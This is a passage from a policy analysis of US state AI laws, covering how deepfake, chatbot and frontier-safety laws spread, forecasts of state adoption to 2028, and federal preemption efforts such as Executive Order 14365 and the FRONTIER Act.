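States may avoid regulation because they want AI companies to invest. Between 2023 and 2025, at least 28 states approved spending on AI education, research or economic development, according to Hayden. Only 12 passed laws with specific duties for AI developers or for those who use their systems. These figures are consistent with states competing for investment but don't prove it, because a state may spend money on AI without considering regulation. Governor Polis's worry about driving away new technology is more direct evidence, because he gave it as a reason to change a law.

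Competition between states should matter most when a company can escape a rule by moving. Companies can choose which state to build a data centre in, and for about 15 years states competed for them with tax breaks. Even that competition has begun to change. Brennen reports that Washington and Maine cut back tax breaks in 2026, and that several states passed laws to protect residents from higher electricity bills.

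Frontier laws are harder for companies to escape by moving. SB 53 isn't limited to models developed or operated in California, and New York's law covers models that companies operate in the state, wherever they developed them. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would probably still have to comply with both laws if it kept its customers in California and New York. States might still reject frontier laws to look friendly to business, so they could compete on reputation even if no company would move.

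ALEC's Right to Compute Act gives legislators a rival model. It draws partly on a 2025 Montana law that requires government restrictions on the lawful private use of computing to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test resembles the strict scrutiny that courts apply to limits on speech. Montana's law still includes a safety rule, which requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure.

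ALEC has spread contentious laws before. It helped "Stand Your Ground" self-defence laws reach other states, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024). A right-to-compute law could slow frontier regulation by giving Republican legislators something else to pass and giving companies an argument against agencies and cities that impose their own rules. But it is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can make exceptions to it. Montana passed a law on election deepfakes within weeks of its right-to-compute law, so a study that treated the right-to-compute law as a refusal to regulate AI would misclassify the state.

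### Does California's law make others unnecessary?

Diffusion researchers usually expect one state's law to make other states more likely to act, but a large state's law could make them less likely to. If every major developer sells in California and publishes a safety framework because California requires it, people in Ohio can read the same framework without Ohio passing a law of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws have together created "a de facto national compliance standard".

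A simple equation shows when this would discourage other states. Let *B* be the benefit of having the rule, *s* the share of that benefit that another state's law already provides, *c* the political credit for passing a law and *k* the cost. Passing it is then worth

(1 − *s*) × *B* + *c* − *k*.

Frontier laws have a high *s* because a published framework is available to everyone. Legislators get modest credit for them because few voters follow the subject. Chatbot laws have a lower *s* because a company can turn on a safeguard for users in California and leave it off for users in Ohio. Legislators also get more credit for these laws because they can tell parents what the law does for their children.

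The record so far fits this reasoning. California and New York were the first states to pass both companion chatbot laws and frontier laws, in the same year. In 2026, ten more states passed companion chatbot laws, but only Illinois passed a frontier law. But the five traits predict the same gap, so the gap cannot show how much California's reach discouraged other states.

Illinois is a problem for the strongest version of the argument because it acted when two larger states already had similar laws. But it also required audits, which neither of the others did, as the equation predicts for a state that wanted more than California already provided. A state may also want incident reports sent to its own officials, penalties that its own attorney general can seek, or a law of its own in case a court strikes down California's. A court could do so because the Constitution limits how far one state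 can regulate business elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's law would be easier to defend on this point than California's SB 53.

Researchers could test the argument by reading committee debates. If legislators reject frontier bills because California already covers the companies, California's law is discouraging other states from passing their own. If they reject the bills as too technical or bad for business, the bills' traits and competition between states are better explanations.

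### Predictions to the end of 2028

The forecasts below are inferences from past adoption rates and the scores above, and none comes from a published study. Each count includes every state that has ever enacted that kind of law, and party control means control on the day the governor signs. The forecasts assume Congress does not override state law in the meantime.

| Law | States so far | By 31 December 2028 | Expected party mix | What would refute the forecast |
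|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfakes | 48 | 49 or 50 | Both parties | Still 48 |
| Election deepfakes | 33 | 36 to 40 | Both parties among the new adopters | 35 or fewer, 41 or more, or new adopters all run by one party |
| Companion chatbots | 12 | 22 to 34 | At least 8 Republican trifectas | 21 or fewer, 35 or more, or fewer than 8 Republican trifectas |
| Frontier safety | 3 | 4 to 9 | At most 2 Republican trifectas | Still 3, 10 or more, or at least 3 Republican trifectas |
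| Broad algorithmic discrimination | 1, since replaced | 1 to 3 | Any new adopters are Democratic trifectas | 4 or more, or any Republican trifecta |

In 2026, 10 of the 48 states without a companion chatbot law adopted one, a hazard of 0.21. If that rate continued for two years, about 14 of the remaining 38 states would adopt, for a total of about 26. The range assumes a hazard between 0.14, a third lower, and 0.36, the rate for election deepfakes in 2024. If fewer than 17 states have a law by the end of 2027, even the bottom of the range will look too high. Four of the 23 Republican trifectas have adopted so far, and about six more would at the same pace, so a minimum of eight in total allows for some slowing.

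The forecast for frontier AI laws rests on much less evidence. States with Democratic trifectas had about 29 chances to adopt in 2025 and 2026, counting each state once a year until it acted, and three adopted. At that rate, about 10% a year, two or three of the remaining 13 would adopt by the end of 2028. The range extends to nine because three adoptions are too few to estimate a rate well. States with Republican trifectas had about 46 chances, and none adopted. New laws will probably keep California's thresholds, since both later states did. If half or more of the new adopters choose different thresholds, California's design is less influential than it now appears.

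For election deepfakes, a steady hazard of 0.23 would bring the total to about 40 states. The lower figure is 36 because the remaining states may be more resistant than those that have already acted. For algorithmic discrimination, states passed one broad law from 2024 to 2026, which suggests about one more by 2028, if any. This forecast covers only laws with a general duty like the one in Colorado's original law, not narrower rules for insurers or employers.

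It is harder to forecast how many states will adopt a right-to-compute law, but adoption should divide clearly by party. The prediction is that no state with a Democratic trifecta will enact one by the end of 2028, and a single exception would refute it.

The trait scores also predict that more states will pass their first chatbot law than their first frontier law in 2027 and 2028. If more states pass their first frontier law instead, the scores leave out something important. A disaster caused by a frontier model could produce that result by making frontier AI as urgent to voters as chatbots are now, much as cheap fakes ended the long pause in election deepfake laws.

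Forecasts about individual bills are even riskier. In March 2026, Transformer judged that of the six bills it was following, only Nebraska's chatbot bill seemed likely to die in committee. Nebraska enacted a chatbot law four weeks later.

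## How does federal preemption change what states do?

Federal officials spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to override state AI laws, a step known as preemption. By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the broad preemption proposals, so states could still enact and enforce their own laws. But the threat of preemption can discourage a state from doing so long before Congress votes. State laws can also prompt Congress to act.

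### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it overrides. This is called express preemption. Section 230, which shields online platforms from claims over their users' posts, has a clause of this kind, and a federal court struck down California's platform law, AB 2655, because it conflicted with Section 230.

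Preemption can also be implied. A court may find that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for states, as with nuclear safety. More often, the court finds a conflict, because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The federal Take It Down Act, for example, gives platforms 48 hours to remove a nonconsensual intimate image after a victim reports it. If a state required platforms to leave reported images up for a week while police investigated, no platform could comply with both laws.

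An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, treaties and federal laws priority over state law, while an executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. An order can bind states only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president power over the subject, and no statute lets the president cancel state AI laws. A president can tell federal lawyers to sue states, ask agencies to use powers they already have, and attach conditions to grants if the law authorizing the grant allows it.

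Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has responded to each federal attempt by arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC campaigns against preemption, but President Trump's own order on state AI laws supports Butler's argument. In it, Trump told officials to draft legislation for Congress, which would have been unnecessary if the order could override state laws by itself.

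### Influence between levels of government

Political scientists call influence between levels of government vertical diffusion. In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Shipan and Volden tested whether cities' smoking restrictions made a statewide law more or less likely. City laws might have a snowball effect by showing state legislators that a policy is workable and popular. They might instead act as a pressure valve, because once the cities most concerned about smoking have their own laws, fewer people demand a state law. Shipan and Volden found that city laws influenced states, but the effect depended on how professional the state legislature was and how strong health advocates were.

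Both effects could operate between states and Congress. Dozens of states had laws on intimate deepfakes before Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which looks like a snowball effect. Thirty-three states have passed election deepfake laws and Congress has passed none, which could be a pressure valve effect, although doubts about free speech explain it just as well. State laws can also influence Congress through companies. A developer that faces different rules in several states may start asking Congress for a single federal law, even one it would have opposed before any state acted.

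These ideas are hard to test because there is only one Congress, so a model of federal adoption has a single case for each policy. An event history model of state adoption can compare fifty legislatures. To study Congress the same way, researchers would have to pool many policies, few of which would resemble AI policy.

Influence in the other direction, from Congress to the states, is coercion. A threat of preemption could deter states that don't want to spend a session on a law that Congress may soon override. It could also lead states to act sooner, if legislators think that laws already in place will survive or want to show Congress what a good law looks like.

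### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, so most bans on intimate deepfakes would have survived, as would Texas's election ban. Labelling rules that rely on fines or lawsuits would have been more likely to be blocked, although a state could have argued that a rule about publishing a video doesn't regulate an AI system. The bill would probably have blocked the laws on frontier models and chatbots that states later passed, which rely mainly on civil penalties.

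The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025, but Republicans in Congress were promoting similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The second attempt also failed. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) released a letter urging congressional leaders to keep a moratorium out of the annual defence bill. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also objected, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

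President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on that list would lose some of their money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, though only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider whether they could reserve grants for states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.

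The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, which it criticised for possibly forcing AI models to give false results. State laws on frontier AI models were also obvious targets, because the order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for such models that would override conflicting state rules.

Deepfake laws were a less likely target, but some could still be included. The Commerce Department's list had to cover laws that might unconstitutionally compel "AI developers or deployers" to disclose information. A federal court later struck down Hawaii's election labelling rule on free speech grounds, so similar laws could belong on the list if a campaign that uses an AI video generator counts as a deployer.

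The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. These exceptions limit only what officials could recommend to Congress. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026, the administration sent Congress its recommendations in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones". The framework has no legal force (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but it is the clearest guide to which state laws the administration wants to remove. Three of its recommendations would affect the laws discussed here.

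States would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House considers an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. That would end state frontier safety laws.

States could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. This would threaten many election deepfake laws. A comedian may lawfully impersonate a candidate, so a campaign could argue that it should be allowed to do the same with a voice generator. Colorado's law would be more open to challenge than Minnesota's because its definition refers to AI and Minnesota's does not.

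States also could not penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This restriction might preempt the part of Tennessee's ELVIS Act that covers distributors of voice-copying software.

Under the framework, states would keep their generally applicable laws on child protection, including bans on child sexual abuse material made with AI. The effect on companion chatbot laws is less clear. These laws protect children, but they apply only to AI products, so a court might not consider them generally applicable.

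### Bills, lawsuits and the position in December 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on some state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override Illinois's frontier bill and similar laws. But Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, told the newspaper that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

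Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could keep general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, and laws protecting minors, so the bill would barely affect deepfake and chatbot laws.

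The FRONTIER Act is also good evidence of state influence on Congress, which may be about to adopt the states' design while taking away their power to use it. The bill uses California's computing threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk, and it would require annual audits, as Illinois does. Among its new provisions, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

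In September 2026, senators were drafting a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Meanwhile, the executive order had produced few legal results. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled. The Federal Trade Commission had a March deadline to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws, but it did not vote until 1 July to seek comments on a proposed statement. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law. Even a final statement would only set out the agency's view, and a state would not have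 to stop enforcing its law until a court agreed.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Trahan has since called for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The president could veto such a bill, so a federal law will probably still need support from both parties. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reached the same conclusion in June, when Republicans controlled Congress. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

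The table summarises what each measure would do to state laws.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | State deepfake laws | State child safety laws | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (House version) | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 | Criminal bans stand, civil rules at risk | Criminal laws stand, chatbot rules blocked | Blocked |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force, but cannot override state law | Labelling rules a possible target | Exempt from the proposed federal law, not from lawsuits | Likely target |
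| White House framework | Advice to Congress | AI-specific election rules at risk | General laws stand, chatbot laws uncertain | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Pending, under revision | Stand | Stand | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Trahan's November proposal | Stand | Stand | Stand if more protective |

### Two federal approaches to deepfakes

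The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, after at least 32 states had passed intimate deepfake laws. It made publishing such images a federal crime, required platforms to remove them, and left state laws in force. State and federal laws mostly serve different purposes, since state prosecutors and victims can pursue the person who made or shared an image, while the federal law requires platforms to remove it.

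It isn't clear that the state laws caused the federal one. Members of Congress and state legislators had seen the same school cases and fake images of Taylor Swift, so those events could explain both. The White House describes the act as a key initiative of the First Lady, Melania Trump, which suggests a cause that has little to do with the states. To show a snowball effect, researchers would need evidence that members of Congress relied on state laws when they wrote the bill or argued for it.

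Better evidence comes from what states did after the federal law passed. Three of the five states that still had no intimate deepfake law in July 2025 passed one within a year, which suggests that the federal law did not relieve the pressure on states to act.

The NO FAKES Act would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI copies, as state digital replica laws do. It would create a federal property right (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove copies that the person had not licensed, and could owe up to $750,000 per work (Tech Times, *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, although some senators wanted to resolve free speech concerns before a final vote (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears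 Senate Panel*). The bill was awaiting a full Senate vote in mid-July (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026) and has not become law.

Unlike the Take It Down Act, the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act would have overridden some state laws by barring people from suing under them over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films. It exempted state laws that existed on 2 January 2025 and those specifically about sexually explicit or election-related replicas. If the 2026 version keeps these terms, Tennessee's ELVIS Act would remain in force because it dates from 2024, but parts of the four replica laws that states passed in 2025 would be overridden.

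The difference probably reflects who wants each law. Victims of intimate deepfakes benefit from both state and federal protection. Record companies, studios and platforms distribute the same works in every state, so a single national right is worth more to them than fifty separate ones.

Congress, like the states, has made more progress on intimate deepfakes than on election deepfakes. By June 2026 the Senate had passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, while a bill against deceptive AI media about federal candidates had only been introduced, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). A federal election deepfake law is therefore unlikely to preempt state laws soon, and the courts pose a greater threat to state election deepfake laws than Congress does.

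### Is there a patchwork?

Supporters of preemption argue that state laws form a "patchwork" of conflicting rules. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained of states going in fifty different directions and cited 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2026. A company that offers a model online reaches every state at once, so it may have to study fifty sets of laws and follow many of them. According to the executive order, this burden falls hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford large legal departments. Another objection to state laws is that if California's rules shape a model that everyone uses, people in Texas live with the decisions of legislators they cannot vote out.

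Hayden disputes this picture. Most bills fail, so the number introduced is a poor measure of what companies must obey. Hayden found that only 33 (12 per cent) of the 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 specifically regulated companies or others that develop or deploy AI. Those 33 came from 12 states. Many of the remaining laws funded research, governed states' own use of AI or punished people who made deepfakes. Hayden also argues that the laws address the same concerns, such as transparency and safety, and could serve as a template for a federal standard.

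The count of 33 weakens the claim that fifty states are regulating AI companies in fifty ways, but the burden could still be large because a single California law can affect every major developer. The count also depends on how one classifies laws, since Hayden separately lists 69 consumer protection laws from 28 states. It covers only laws passed through the end of 2025. In 2026, ten more states passed companion chatbot laws and Illinois passed a frontier AI law, which would raise the count by at least a third.

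Neither side's numbers measure how much the rules conflict. New York's deadline for reporting serious incidents is shorter than California's, but a developer that meets it satisfies both. Complying with both then costs roughly as much as complying with the stricter rule, plus the lawyers' time needed to identify it. The argument for preemption would be much stronger if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's, but the three frontier laws do not appear to conflict in that way.

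Diffusion also makes a patchwork of state laws less likely. New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds for frontier AI laws, and all twelve companion chatbot laws share two basic duties to users. When states copy each other, companies avoid some of the cost of complying with fifty different sets of rules. But states also copy each other's mistakes, and their definitions may still differ slightly for years, as they have for election deepfakes.

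Supporters and critics of preemption are closer than they sound in their slogans. Hayden accepts that a carefully written federal standard could be useful and favours a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let states keep stronger protections for children and consumers. The two sides mainly disagree about whether Congress should set a minimum or a maximum standard, and whether it should remove state rules before writing adequate federal ones.

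### Did federal threats deter states in 2026?

The executive order came a month before most legislatures met, so their 2026 sessions are a rough test of whether it deterred states from passing AI laws. Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. The average among states that passed any rose from about 3.1 laws to 3.8.

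Part of the fall occurred because Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, which all passed AI laws in 2025, had no regular session in 2026. Excluding them, the number of states passing AI laws probably fell from 35 to 29. Federal pressure could explain that drop of six states, but so could election-year politics or a shortage of new ideas.

Differences by party control offer little evidence that Republican legislators deferred to a Republican president. By July, 14 of 23 Republican trifectas (about 61 per cent) had enacted an AI law, compared with 11 of 16 Democratic ones (69 per cent). Two more Republican states would have closed the gap. Three of the Republican states that had not acted were almost certainly Montana, North Dakota and Texas. Leaving them out raises the Republican share to 14 of 20, or 70 per cent, about the same as the Democratic share.

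In any case, a gap in either direction between Republican and Democratic states would have been consistent with some version of deterrence. Republican states might hold back out of loyalty, or they might feel safe because the administration directed most of its criticism at Democratic states. Democratic states had more to fear from the task force but also more reason to defy it.

Broadband money should give a cleaner test of deterrence, because states with more to lose should be more cautious about passing AI laws. Brennen found that states with a new AI law had an average of $742.2 million in funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, while those without one had $920.9 million. This difference appears to support deterrence.

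The difference depends heavily on two large states. California had no AI law in July but enacted one in September. Brennen calculated that counting California among the states with laws would bring the averages to $873.7 million for states with laws and $779.6 million for those without, but these two figures appear to be swapped. Multiplying each average by its number of states and adding the results should give the same national total before and after the move, about $40.9 billion, and it does so only if the figures are switched. With the correction, states with AI laws average $779.6 million and those without average $873.7 million. The gap shrinks by almost half, but states without laws still have the higher average.

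Texas accounts for the rest. It received about $3.3 billion, more than any other state, and had no regular session in 2026 in which to legislate. Excluding Texas reverses the result, because the average for states that had not legislated falls to about $745 million, below the average for states that had.

| Comparison | States with a new AI law | States without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | $742.2 million | $920.9 million |
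| With California moved (corrected) | $779.6 million | $873.7 million |
| With California moved and Texas left out | $779.6 million | About $745 million |

Even if a gap survived these checks, its cause would be unclear. BEAD gave more money to states with many homes that lacked fast internet, so funding partly reflects a state's size and how rural it is, and both could affect its interest in AI laws. The averages also seem to cover each state's whole allocation, but the order threatened only the money not needed to build networks, so a state with a large allocation might have had little at risk. The comparison also includes every AI law, although a state that passed a child safety law faced much less risk than one that passed a frontier law.

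In their new laws, states moved towards child safety and data centres, two subjects the order had told officials to leave out of their proposed federal law. Brennen suggests that these exemptions may have reduced the order's chilling effect, but acknowledges that both subjects would probably have attracted legislators anyway. Chatbot laws also have traits that would probably have helped them spread faster than frontier laws even without a federal threat.

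Deepfake laws provide a comparison group, because the administration has shown little interest in overriding most of them. By July 2026 legislators had enacted about 9 per cent fewer deepfake laws than a year earlier, and about 10 per cent fewer AI laws of all kinds. If the order had deterred many laws, the total should have fallen more than the number of deepfake laws did. The similar declines are only weak evidence against a large effect, because deepfake laws make up much of the total and nearly every state already had one.

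A better study would compare bills on threatened and exempt subjects within the same state, before and after December 2025. If frontier AI and algorithmic discrimination bills declined relative to chatbot bills, and declined most in states that stood to lose more money, deterrence would be the most likely explanation. The study would also need to cover bills and committee votes, not just enacted laws, because some sponsors may respond to the threat by never filing a bill.

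Colorado shows why states' motives are hard to establish. It weakened its law after the president criticised it and the Justice Department sued, but this isn't clear evidence of coercion, because Governor Polis had asked for changes before the order existed. The threat may have affected the timing or the final text, but the outcome alone isn't enough to tell.

### How the wording of a federal law would change state behaviour

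A federal ceiling, which bars states from going further than Congress has, would stop new state laws on the subjects it covers. If the July version of the FRONTIER Act passed, the number of states with frontier laws should stay at three, and legislators who wanted to regulate AI would turn to chatbots and other exempt subjects.

Most states would have little reason to copy SB 53 if a federal floor already required the same disclosures everywhere. The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general receive developers' reports and seek penalties, which would remove two reasons for a state to have its own law. The states that still acted would therefore probably pass stricter laws than the federal one. If several states instead passed near-copies of the federal law, a desire for political credit would explain this better than a need for protection.

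Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A shorter reporting deadline is easy to compare, but a state law with a shorter deadline and weaker audits is harder to judge. The answer could depend on whether a court compares whole laws or individual provisions.

A federal bill would also encourage states to pass laws quickly if it spared those passed before a future cut-off date. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act spared older state laws, but its cut-off date had already passed when the sponsors introduced the bill, so no state could gain by hurrying. The FRONTIER Act's ban on "new" duties is ambiguous. A legislator might read it as sparing any law already in force and rush to pass one, even though Trahan's office lists three existing laws among the Act's targets.
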